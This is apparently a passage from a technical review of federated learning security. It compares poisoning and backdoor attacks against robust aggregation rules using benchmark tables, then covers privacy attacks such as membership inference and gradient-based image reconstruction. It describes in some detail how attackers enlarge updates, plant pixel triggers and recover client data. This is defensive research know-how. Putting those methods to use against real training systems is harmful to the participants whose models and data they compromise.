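|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

When the number of clients rises from 100 to 200, Krum compares about four times as many pairs, but the reported traffic only doubles, so the traffic figure for 200 clients may be too low.

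The common factor $r$ is also a weakness. For the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt the difference between every two clients' values for each parameter, multiplied by $r$. Suppose two clients collude with a server and tell it their values, 1.0 and 1.2. If the decrypted difference between them is 0.6, $r$ must be 3, and the server can then calculate the other clients' values from their differences. The stated guarantee, that updates stay private as long as one server is honest, therefore seems to also require that no server colludes with clients.

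Kasyap and colleagues found that simple limits on update size took about one second for a model with 818,000 parameters, compared with 4,742 seconds for *RoFL*. But *RoFL* needs only one server, and Ma and colleagues argue that independent servers are rarely realistic because one organisation usually runs all of them. In a consortium of banks, two members could more plausibly run a server each.

Touat and colleagues remove the server. Their participants find the median through secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result from inputs they keep secret. They repeatedly count how many values are at or below a chosen number. If the values are −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.2, one is at or below 0 and all five are at or below 2, so the median is between 0 and 2. Three are at or below 1, so the median is too, and further counts narrow the range. A dishonest participant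 can change each count by at most one, and the participants reveal only counts with added noise.

They do this in small committees, which reduces the traffic, but it is still very large. If 10% of participants are malicious, the busiest participant must transfer 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 participants and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. Transferring 392 gigabytes takes about 52 minutes at one gigabit per second.

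Robust rules can also run inside protected server hardware, of the kind Google now uses for Gboard. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists this as one way to combine privacy with robustness. Using protected hardware avoids most of the cryptographic work, but clients have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

### Sums over small groups

The server can also divide the clients into random groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This is bucketing with hidden updates, as in the *SHARE* system. It can also reduce the masking work, because 50 clients in ten groups of five need masks for 100 pairs instead of 1,225. *CQSA* (2026) applies the same idea to quantum secure aggregation.

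Smaller groups make the robust rule more effective but weaken privacy. If the 50 clients are split into ten groups of five, a single attacker leaves nine of the ten group averages clean. With ten attackers, each group has only a 31% chance of containing none, so about three averages are clean and the median is usually corrupted. Groups of two would leave most averages clean, but each client could then work out its partner's update. Touat and colleagues object that even larger groups leak more than a single overall sum.

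### How far a bound on influence limits poisoning

Differential privacy limits poisoning because it limits how much any one client, including a malicious one, can change the model. Suppose that, without the attacker, training would produce a model with a certain backdoor 1% of the time. If the whole training process protects clients with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one malicious client can raise this to at most 2.7%. The limit rises to 20% for three attackers and exceeds 100% for ten, so it gives no protection against ten.

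The guarantee must cover whole clients and all rounds. Protecting single records is not enough, because the attacker controls all of its client's records and can replace the update. The server, or a proof, must also enforce the maximum update length. Noise that clients add themselves provides no such protection, since a malicious client can leave it out. Weak differential privacy, a backdoor defence, adds too little noise for a formal guarantee and provides no useful limit of this kind.

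Even without noise, limiting the length of each client's update stops some attacks. Lycklama and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, and on CIFAR-10, with 40. Without a limit, one malicious client that took part in a single round could plant a backdoor by enlarging its update 30-fold or 100-fold, but a suitable limit prevented this. When the attacker took part in every round, the limit still kept backdoors for common inputs, such as green cars labelled as birds, below 10% accuracy.

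The limit failed against rare inputs. A persistent attacker taught the model to misread European-style sevens, reaching 50% backdoor accuracy after 75 rounds, and to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, reaching 50% after 500. Adding a small pixel pattern to common images made them rare enough for the attack to succeed too. The limit also failed when attackers made up a large share of the clients selected each round. Even backdoors for common inputs exceeded 50% accuracy when attackers were 27% of the selected clients on digits and 50% on CIFAR-10.

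Lycklama and colleagues consider persistent attackers unlikely in large phone systems. But in a cross-silo system, even one corrupt bank is persistent enough for the attack.

Noise is expected to help against backdoors that target rare inputs because it makes a model less able to memorise unusual examples. But it also makes the model less able to memorise examples from an honest hospital with a few patients who have a rare disease.

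## Which poisoning attacks and defences come out ahead under one shared setup?

Designers of defences usually choose the attacks, data and settings for their own tests, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Two groups have run many attacks and defences under a common setup: Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues for their 2022 survey, and Zhang and colleagues for their 2025 benchmark, FLPoison. FLPoison covers 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training procedures and two ways of dividing the data.

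| | Survey (2022) | FLPoison (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Digits (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 |
| Division of the data | Non-IID only | IID, and non-IID with a Dirichlet α of 0.5 |
| Participants | 30 or 50 in each round | Every client in every round |
| Attackers | 1 of 30, 5 of 30 or 10 of 50 | 5, 10 or 24 of 50 in a test of the attackers' share |
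| Attacks | Three untargeted, two backdoors | Eight model-poisoning, seven data-poisoning or hybrid |
| Defences | Eight | 17 |

All the datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 10%. Neither group tested text models, though the backdoor benchmark *BackFed* (2025) includes them. Both also had to choose fixed training settings for honest clients, and *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) finds that two of these settings, batch size and learning rate, vary considerably across 15 papers on backdoors.

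### Untargeted attacks with enlarged updates

The survey has three untargeted attacks. The attackers shuffle their labels at random, train on images from outside the dataset, or send random parameters within the range of the global model's own. In all three they enlarge their updates, as in model replacement, and repeat the same attack in every round. Random parameters did the most damage. With five attackers among 30 participants, accuracy was as follows:

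| Rule | EMNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 96.5% | 87.1% | 83.5% |
| Plain average | 9.9% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Median | 93.5% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Krum | 86.5% | 74.5% | 71.6% |
| Multi-Krum, keeping 5 | 92.2% | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Multi-Krum, keeping 20 | 95.7% | 87.5% | 84.8% |
| Bulyan, f = 1 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
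| Bulyan, f = 5 | 93.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |

Krum kept the attackers' updates out but still lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points, and Multi-Krum did better as it kept more updates. This fits the way the data were divided. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each client held only some of the ten labels, so the single update Krum keeps can't train the model on all the classes.

The data poisoning attacks did less damage. With plain averaging, five clients with shuffled labels reduced accuracy to 42.1% on digits and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, and images from outside the dataset reduced it to 44.0% and 19.2%. Multi-Krum with 20 updates again came close to the accuracy without an attack.

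Some defended models were more accurate under attack than the plain average was without one. On CIFAR-10, for example, the median reached 86.6% under attack, compared with 83.5% for the plain average without one. Robust rules may suit these data better than averaging does, or accuracy may vary by a few points from run to run. We can't tell which, because the survey's tables give only means, with no measure of spread and no results for the defences without an attack. The difference on digits between Multi-Krum (95.7%) and Bulyan (93.7%) is therefore weak evidence for preferring either, but a fall to 10% is too large to put down to a few points of variation.

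### Why one attacker did more harm than five

When the server combined participants' updates with a plain average, an attack that shuffled training labels lowered digit-recognition accuracy to 15.9% with one attacker among 30 participants, but only to 42.1% with five attackers. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues explain that the attackers divide the factor used to enlarge their updates among themselves, so each update is enlarged less when there are more attackers.

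The division can't be the whole explanation, because the average adds the parts together again. Write $\Delta_i$ for the change that attacker $i$ wants. The attackers' contribution to an ordinary average of 30 updates is

$$\text{one attacker: } \frac{30\,\Delta_1}{30} = \Delta_1, \qquad \text{five attackers: } \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{5} 6\,\Delta_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Delta_i$$

If all five attackers aimed for the same change, they would do exactly as much damage as one. But clients that shuffle their labels independently learn different mistakes, which partly cancel. The average of five unrelated changes of equal length is about 45% as long as each change ($1/\sqrt{5}$). Random parameters cancel in the same way, yet the plain average stayed at about 10% however many attackers there were, presumably because even the weakened attack was strong enough to ruin the model.

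A lone attacker is the worst case for a plain average but often the easiest for a robust rule to handle. With shuffled labels, the trimmed mean's accuracy on digits was 94.2% against one attacker, 87.3% against five of 30 and 83.7% against ten of 50. A server can easily discard one very long update, but several shorter ones may exceed the number of values it is set to discard.

Because the enlargement is divided in this way, the survey can't show how damage grows with the number of attackers alone. FLPoison tests this more directly. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 of 50 clients on MNIST, average accuracy fell by 15% under the Gaussian attack, 31% under the Fang attack and 35% under sign flipping.

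### How one parameter decided Bulyan's result

Bulyan was among the best defences in the survey with one value of its parameter $f$ and useless with another. The server drops $2f$ clients (Rodríguez-Barroso 2023, journal version). With $f = 1$ it drops two, which can be enough for one attacker but not for five. With $f = 5$ it drops ten, just enough to remove all the attackers in the test with 50 participants, where Bulyan kept 95.1% accuracy on digits.

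The text of the survey gives the two values as 1 and 2, while the tables give 1 and 5. The tables are more likely to be right, because with $f = 2$ the server would drop only four clients and leave in at least one of the five attackers. The results in that row show no sign of a remaining attacker.

Bulyan with $f = 1$ unexpectedly fell to 9.9% on Fashion-MNIST against a single attacker with random parameters, although it kept 95.9% on digits and 85.2% on CIFAR-10. Dropping two clients should have been enough to stop one attacker. One unlucky run can't explain the result, because a mean this close to guessing requires nearly every run to have failed.

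An operator seldom knows how many attackers there are and so can't be sure of choosing the right $f$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a similar problem in newer experiments with Bulyan, whose performance depended notably on whether the server shortlisted 20, 40 or 50 updates, but much less on how many it finally averaged.

### Attacks that resemble honest updates

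Distance-based rules most easily reject updates with a very large norm. Most of FLPoison's eight model-poisoning attacks are subtler, including "A Little Is Enough", inner-product manipulation, Fang, Min-Max and Min-Sum. The table gives mean accuracy over all eight attacks. Its IID and non-IID columns each average the results for two training procedures, FedSGD and FedOpt.

| Rule | MNIST, all | IID | Non-IID | CIFAR-10, all | IID | Non-IID |
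|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 73% | 52% | 57.2% | 60% | 54% |
| Median | 72.5% | 89% | 56% | 68.8% | 72% | 66% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 90% | 63% | 67.4% | 75% | 60% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 83.3% | 96% | 70% | 69.8% | 76% | 64% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 94% | 90% | 72.0% | 74% | 70% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged over all the rules was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 models were mediocre from the start, which leaves little room for the defences to differ.

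Five well-known rules did worse on MNIST than the plain average they are meant to improve on. Krum averaged 58.4%, Multi-Krum 57.2%, Bulyan 56.4%, the trimmed mean 59.1% and the geometric median 59.5%. All five beat the plain average on CIFAR-10, by between 3 and 10 points. Bucketing came last on both datasets, with 38.5% and 41.1%, although it is meant to help with non-IID data. It also came last on IID data, so skewed data can't be the only reason.

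Some of these attacks, such as "A Little Is Enough", mainly threaten robust rules. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also finds the plain average competitive against "A Little Is Enough". In the same experiments, Krum was effective against *PoisonedFL* on CIFAR-10 but collapsed under Min-Max and Min-Sum on Fashion-MNIST. A mean score over eight attacks hides such failures, which a real attacker would look for.

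The attacks' own ranking changed with the dataset. These are mean accuracies over all the rules, so lower figures indicate stronger attacks:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
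| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |

Random noise, the crudest attack, was the strongest on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST only mimicry was weaker. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to defences that look for outliers without using a robust statistic such as the median. "A Little Is Enough" had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 because the standard formula gave too small a shift, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to tune it by hand. A defence's average therefore depends partly on attacks that nobody tuned for the dataset.

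As the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24 of 50, FLTrust and divide-and-conquer lost only about 1% of their accuracy, FLAME about 20% and Krum about 35%. In a timing test with a small network on MNIST, however, divide-and-conquer took 735 times as long as plain averaging, whereas most rules based on robust statistics took 15 to 53 times as long. DeepSight, which runs each model on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.71 million times as long.

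### Backdoors

In the survey's pattern backdoors, the trigger was one black pixel on digits, a small cross on clothing, and a white pixel in each corner of CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rates on test images with the trigger were:

| Defence | EMNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 100% | 94.4% | 99% |
| Median | 1.5% | 5.3% | 18.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.4% | 6.5% | 17.0% |
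| Norm clipping | 5.3% | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Weak differential privacy | 1.8% | 7.4% | 17.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.8% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

The robust learning rate had the lowest attack success rate on every dataset and kept main-task accuracy at 96.2%, 87.0% and 85.6%. The survey doesn't give the success rate for an unattacked model, so part of the 6.1% success rate on CIFAR-10 may be ordinary mistakes.

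In a second kind of backdoor, the attackers picked some of their own images and taught the model to label them "0". This worked on 82% to 94% of the chosen images without a defence, and on at most 1.4% with the robust learning rate. In the table by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, the attack on digits succeeded more often with norm clipping (87.6%) than without any defence (82.3%), although they write that every defence brought a substantial improvement. Adding noise at the same clipping limit lowered the success rate to 15.7%.

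FLPoison has a wider range of such attacks, and its results are less encouraging. The following averages cover all seven data-poisoning and hybrid attacks, six of them backdoors and one a targeted exchange of labels:

| Rule | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Median | 90.1% | 42.4% | 73.7% | 54.5% |
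| Norm clipping | 91.5% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 88.4% | 29.1% | 61.8% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 92.7% | 32.5% | 68.0% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 87.5% | 27.8% | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 86.9% | 53.2% | 69.5% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 94.2% | 18.8% | 71.3% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 95.3% | 22.2% | 67.8% | 17.9% |

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan were designed for untargeted attacks but did well here, particularly on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend including Krum and Multi-Krum in tests of data poisoning, and FLAME, a backdoor defence, in tests of model poisoning. *LiBRA* (2026) offers some independent support. Krum and Multi-Krum kept attack success below 40% in all 11 of its configurations. Bulyan did so in ten, but a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 reached 52.8% against it. The 40% limit is generous, however, because a backdoor that works in one attempt out of three is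 still a serious breach.

FLTrust's 46.3% on CIFAR-10 contrasts with its newer result in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), where ten clients fine-tuned an existing model. There, FLTrust kept backdoor success near zero until every client was malicious. All ten clients had a positive trust score in every round, so it never excluded any of them, but it did limit each update to the length of the server's own. With half the clients malicious, success still rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, when training ended. FLPoison trains for at least 500 rounds and poisons 20 of the 64 images in each batch, while *Federated Art Chase* poisons a fifth of the attackers' data. The longer training gives a slow-growing backdoor more time to develop, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

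BadNets, the simplest backdoor, was also the most successful, averaging 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. In this attack, the attacker only adds triggers and changes labels. Alternating minimisation reached 43.0% on MNIST but 5.1% on CIFAR-10, and Neurotoxin reached 52.2% and 25.5%. Zhang and colleagues think these two attacks transferred poorly between datasets because they have more parameters to tune.

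They also conclude that most backdoors are stronger under FedOpt, where several local steps give the attacker time to train the backdoor, and that untargeted attacks are stronger under FedSGD. The conclusion about backdoors has exceptions. On IID data, Neurotoxin's success rate rose from 15.2% under FedSGD to 74.6% under FedOpt on MNIST, but fell from 26.8% to 17.2% on CIFAR-10.

### A single score for accuracy and attack success

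To rank defences against these seven attacks, Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures into one, which they call targeted defence robustness:

$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate}$$

A perfect defence scores 2. On IID CIFAR-10 data under FedSGD, FLAME had 74.6% accuracy and 12.3% attack success, while the plain average had 65.9% and 72.2%. The rules' mean accuracy without an attack was 74.7% in this setting. With that figure as the denominator, FLAME scores about 1.00 + 0.88 = 1.88, and the plain average scores about 0.88 + 0.28 = 1.16.

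Over all settings, only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75. A score of 1.75 could mean full accuracy with a backdoor that works 25% of the time, or 85% of the original accuracy with one that works 10% of the time, and an operator might accept only one of these. Broken models also score too high. In the same setting, a model that labels every image "cat", with 10% accuracy and no attack success, would score 0.13 + 1 = 1.13, almost as much as the plain average, which classifies most ordinary images correctly.

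### The loss on non-IID data

The best defences scored about 1.8 on this measure with IID data and about 1.6 with non-IID data. Under model poisoning on MNIST, switching to non-IID data lowered accuracy by 26 points for divide-and-conquer, 27 for FLAME and 33 for the median, but only about 5 for FLTrust. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data under FedSGD, FLAME's mean was 51.7%, barely above the 51.1% for plain averaging.

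Under FedSGD, Multi-Krum performed worse on non-IID data on both datasets. On MNIST, attack success rose from 11.8% to 44.4%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate stayed at about 9%, but main-task accuracy fell from 73.7% to 52.0%.

Non-IID data also made some attacks far stronger. Under FedSGD on MNIST, average accuracy against Min-Max was 87.2% on IID data and 27.6% on non-IID data, and against Min-Sum it was 87.9% and 26.0%. Without an attack, moving to non-IID data lowered accuracy by only about three points. Min-Max and Min-Sum both exploit the differences between honest updates, which grow when clients hold different data.

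Zhang and colleagues say that the Gaussian attack and sign flipping are less effective on non-IID data. Their MNIST results support this for the Gaussian attack but show the opposite for sign flipping, which left an average accuracy of 51.5% on IID data and 42.3% on non-IID data under FedSGD. The setup was also not fully uniform, because they lowered the learning rate for some defences on non-IID data so that training would converge.

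### Unequal information and missing results

FLTrust's lead under model poisoning reflects both its aggregation rule and its server's clean dataset, which had the same distribution as the clients' data. Its rivals had to judge updates without such a dataset. A fairer test would compare FLTrust with other defences that use one, such as loss-based rejection. The advantage seems consistent. In tests with 100 clients reported in *XFED*, FLTrust lost at most 8.8 points under any attack, while the median lost up to 37.

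Among defences that need no clean data, divide-and-conquer had the highest average against model poisoning, and on IID data it even beat FLTrust. But it may also have had an advantage, because *Compression Footprints as Security Signals* points out that its server must know the number of malicious clients, or a reliable upper limit. Zhang and colleagues list it as needing no such limit. The median doesn't need this information, so its smaller improvement over plain averaging is more useful to an operator who can't estimate how many clients are corrupt.

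FoolsGold has no averages for CIFAR-10, and DeepSight has none for data poisoning on that dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gaps to running errors caused by parameters that didn't suit the new dataset. The gaps affect 88 of the 2,040 settings, though some of the runs may have finished. An overall average for FoolsGold would cover only MNIST, the easier dataset, so it couldn't be compared fairly with the others. A defence that fails to run on a new dataset without retuning also has a practical weakness for operators, which the missing averages don't show.

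### Where the two studies disagree

Six defences appear in both studies. The survey's figures below are for the random-parameters attack on EMNIST digits, with five attackers among 30 participants, and the pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10. The FLPoison figures are the averages for MNIST under model poisoning and CIFAR-10 under data poisoning.

| Rule | Accuracy: survey | Accuracy: FLPoison | Attack success: survey | Attack success: FLPoison |
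|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.9% | 62.4% | 99% | 57.9% |
| Median | 93.5% | 72.5% | 18.3% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.3% | 59.1% | 17.0% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 86.5% | 58.4% | Not tested | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 95.7% (keeping 20) | 57.2% | Not tested | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 93.7% (f = 5) | 56.4% | Not tested | 11.3% |
| Norm clipping | Not tested | 77.9% | 13.1% | 54.5% |

The survey's results differ most from FLPoison's on Multi-Krum, which was the survey's best defence against untargeted attacks but did worse than plain averaging in FLPoison. The most likely reason is that the attacks were different. The survey's attackers sent enlarged updates that were far from the honest ones even when the honest clients' data differed. Several of FLPoison's attackers keep their updates within the range of the honest ones, which makes them hard to detect by distance.

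The same difference may explain the results of norm clipping. In the survey, clipping cut backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 13.1%. In FLPoison it made almost no difference, as backdoor success was 54.5% with clipping and 57.9% with the plain average. The survey's backdoor had also lowered the plain average's main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 41.3%, which suggests that the false updates had very large norms. BadNets attackers don't enlarge their updates, so clipping has little effect on them.

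In both the survey and FLPoison, the results suggest that simple rules can match complicated ones, but the evidence is much stronger for the median than for the trimmed mean. The median improved on the plain average in all four columns. The trimmed mean failed completely against random parameters, and in FLPoison it was worse than plain averaging on both measures shown here. Both sources also show that parameter settings can matter as much as the choice of method, most clearly for Bulyan in the survey and for FoolsGold, DeepSight and the more elaborate attacks in FLPoison.

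Neither study can show which defence works best overall against backdoors. FLPoison leaves out the robust learning rate, which did best in the survey. The survey leaves out FLAME and FLTrust, and it doesn't test Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan against backdoors, the type of attack these three defences handled best in FLPoison.

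## Which privacy attacks and defences come out ahead under one shared setup?

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested privacy attacks as well as poisoning in their 2022 survey. The membership attack did little better than guessing, while one of the three reconstruction attacks succeeded in every trial when no defence was used. Later tests with other data and more realistic training had more mixed results for both kinds of attack.

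### Membership inference with four clients

For membership inference, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues imagined a few banks or hospitals training a model together. They gave each of four clients a random sample half the size of the whole dataset. The server attacked the clients using Nasr and colleagues' isolation attack. It observed five of the 300 rounds and learned to recognise training records from 4,000 of each client's records and 4,000 that no client held.

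The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. As a defence, each client added noise with ε = 3.

| Dataset | AUC, no noise | AUC, with noise | Model accuracy, no noise | Model accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
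| Digits | 0.502 | 0.497 | 99.0% | 67.2% |
| Clothing | 0.546 | 0.499 | 91.0% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 86.2% | 68.6% |

The noise removed the leak, but the leak was already small, and the clients lost 18 to 33 percentage points of accuracy. The experiment is also a weak test of the noise, because a guarantee of ε = 3 would still allow an attack to be right 95% of the time. The AUC of 0.5 therefore partly reflects how poor this attack was. Accuracy fell least on CIFAR-10, which Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues attribute to the pretrained network used for that dataset.

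Nasr and colleagues' own isolation attack was right 84% of the time on a network trained on CIFAR-100. The gap probably comes from how much the models memorised. A model that correctly classifies 99% of new digits produces similar outputs for them and for the digits it trained on. CIFAR-100, however, has only 500 training images per class, which encourages memorising.

The large loss of accuracy from the defence may not be typical either. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, finds that most defences against membership inference improve privacy substantially with negligible loss of accuracy. The survey tested one defence at one noise level, so it can't show whether a method that loses less accuracy would have stopped the same small leak.

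### What an average score hides

Two attacks with the same AUC can be very different threats. Suppose each attack scores 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with a cutoff that wrongly flags only one non-member. The first attack shifts all members' scores up slightly. If its scores follow normal distributions and its AUC is 0.551, it flags about two members. The second attack recognises 102 members with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is also 0.551 (0.102 × 1 + 0.898 × 0.5), but it flags about 103 members.

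The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members that an attacker flags at such a strict cutoff. In the example, the true-positive rate is either 0.2% or 10.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For a hospital, the attack that exposes a hundred patients almost without error is much worse. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues report only accuracy and AUC, so their 0.551 on CIFAR-10 could come from either kind of attack.

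Newer studies report both measures. *United We Defend* (2026) uses them to test seven attacks that track how the model responds to a record over many rounds. Some of the attacks are run from the server and others from a client. Ten clients with IID data train for up to 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, a larger set of small photographs.

### Stronger attacks and other data

*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) compares a passive membership attack with attacks that also use false updates to make members easier to recognise. The scores below are for Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, with IID clients. Higher scores mean stronger attacks. FedPoisonMIA is the study's own attack.

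| Attack | Plain average | Differential privacy | Only the largest entries sent | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.643 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.583 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.820 |
| AGREvader | 0.804 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
| FedPoisonMIA | 0.897 | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.913 |

These hospital records leaked far more than the survey's images. On CIFAR-10, the passive attack scored only 0.580 and gradient ascent 0.727. Gradient ascent helped on both datasets, but in the survey it lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.551 to 0.528. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues suspect they did not calibrate it well, since it is hard to tune. The median, a defence against poisoning, weakened the passive attack but slightly strengthened FedPoisonMIA.

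Differential privacy barely helped here, yet it removed the leak entirely in the survey. Each result applies only to the ε and attack tested. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) therefore tests several levels of ε. Its attack combines many signals rather than just one, such as the loss, because a weak attack can make any defence look sufficient. The study also uses genomic data from a challenge run by NIST, the US standards institute, because researchers may bias the result if they divide the data among clients themselves.

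### Reconstructing one image from one gradient

For reconstruction, the survey turned to clients with very little data, such as phones. Each client sent the gradient of a single image, computed on LeNet, a small early image classifier. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues compared the original gradient search by Zhu and colleagues, a variant by Wei and others, and Geiping and colleagues' attack, which matches the gradient's direction. They ran each attack 25 times at four stages of training. These are the shares of successful trials:

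| Attack | Dataset | Untrained | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Digits | 100% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Clothing | 100% | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 96% | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| Wei and others | Digits | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wei and others | Clothing | 100% | 32% | 12% | 24% |
| Wei and others | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 96% | 84% | 80% |
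| Geiping and colleagues | All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model learns digits and clothing quickly, and images then produce only small gradients, which hampers attacks that match the gradient's exact values. CIFAR-10 takes longer to learn, so its gradients remain informative. Small differences in the table mean little, since 60% and 68% are only two trials apart.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the mean squared error was below 0.5 and the structural similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) was above 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey picture meets the error limit, so only the similarity condition is hard to meet. They state these conditions for Zhu's and Wei's attacks but not for Geiping's, so its perfect success rate may have been measured by a different standard. They also gave Zhu's and Wei's attacks a favourable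 starting pattern. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, have since designed an attack to be less sensitive to its starting point.

Two defences did well, random noise and gradient compression. Noise with a variance of 0.01 stopped all three attacks on every dataset. Compression stopped Zhu's and Wei's attacks, but Geiping's still succeeded in 4% of trials on digits, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on clothing. Compression removes a gradient's small entries, which changes its direction only slightly. That may be why Geiping's attack, which is based on direction, still sometimes works.

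However, the survey tested these defences only on an untrained model and did not measure how much they reduce accuracy. The same noise might protect a trained model better because its gradients are smaller, but this does not apply to compression. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues conclude that these attacks pose a high risk, but also that privacy attacks need "very peculiar settings" to succeed.

### Larger batches and more local steps

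Two later studies tested more realistic settings and reached opposite conclusions. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes reconstruction attacks as constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly, and presents a better attack, FedLeak. Both studies assume a passive server that sees each client's update.

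The FedLeak attack matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries and dampens steps that would overshoot. Based on a review of practice, Fan and colleagues used a setup with 100 clients, batches of 16 to 64, pretrained networks and up to 12 local steps. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 16, FedLeak reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.1 dB, while Geiping's attack, which never failed in the survey, reached only 10.3 dB. On photographs of skin lesions with batches of 64, FedLeak reached 22.2 dB.

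Local steps reduced the quality of reconstructions in both studies. Du and colleagues measured quality on batches of four CIFAR-10 images using LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed by a neural network. Fan and colleagues used batches of 16 microscope images of lung and colon tissue.

| Local steps | Du and colleagues: LPIPS (lower is closer) | Fan and colleagues: dB (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
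| 1 | 0.019 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 14.3 |
| 12 | Not tested | 13.6 |

Du and colleagues treat any image with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable, so by their standard, two steps defeated this attack. Knowing the client's batch size hardly helped the attacker. With ten mini-batches, the LPIPS was 0.143 with that knowledge and 0.145 without it. Batches above about 30 images or resolutions above 64 by 64 pixels also made the attack difficult.

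Fan and colleagues' result of 13.6 dB is notable because their 12 steps cover about 190 images, although they expect only a small portion of images to be recognisable at that level. Their clients also used a learning rate of 0.0001, which is so low that the parameters barely move in 12 steps and the update stays close to a single large gradient. A higher rate would probably have made the attack harder.

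The two groups also disagree about how training stage affects reconstruction. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds and found that reconstruction worked only early in training. For one network, reconstruction quality stayed below 10 dB after about round 15. Fan and colleagues attacked pretrained networks as late as round 10,000 and saw little change after the first few rounds.

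### When is a reconstruction a breach?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. FedLeak's average LPIPS on the tissue images was 0.345, far above Du and colleagues' limit. Yet three volunteers judged that 20.4% of its reconstructions clearly showed the same thing as the original, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack that used a generative model. *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 107 publications and concluded that image similarity measures often understate the privacy risk.

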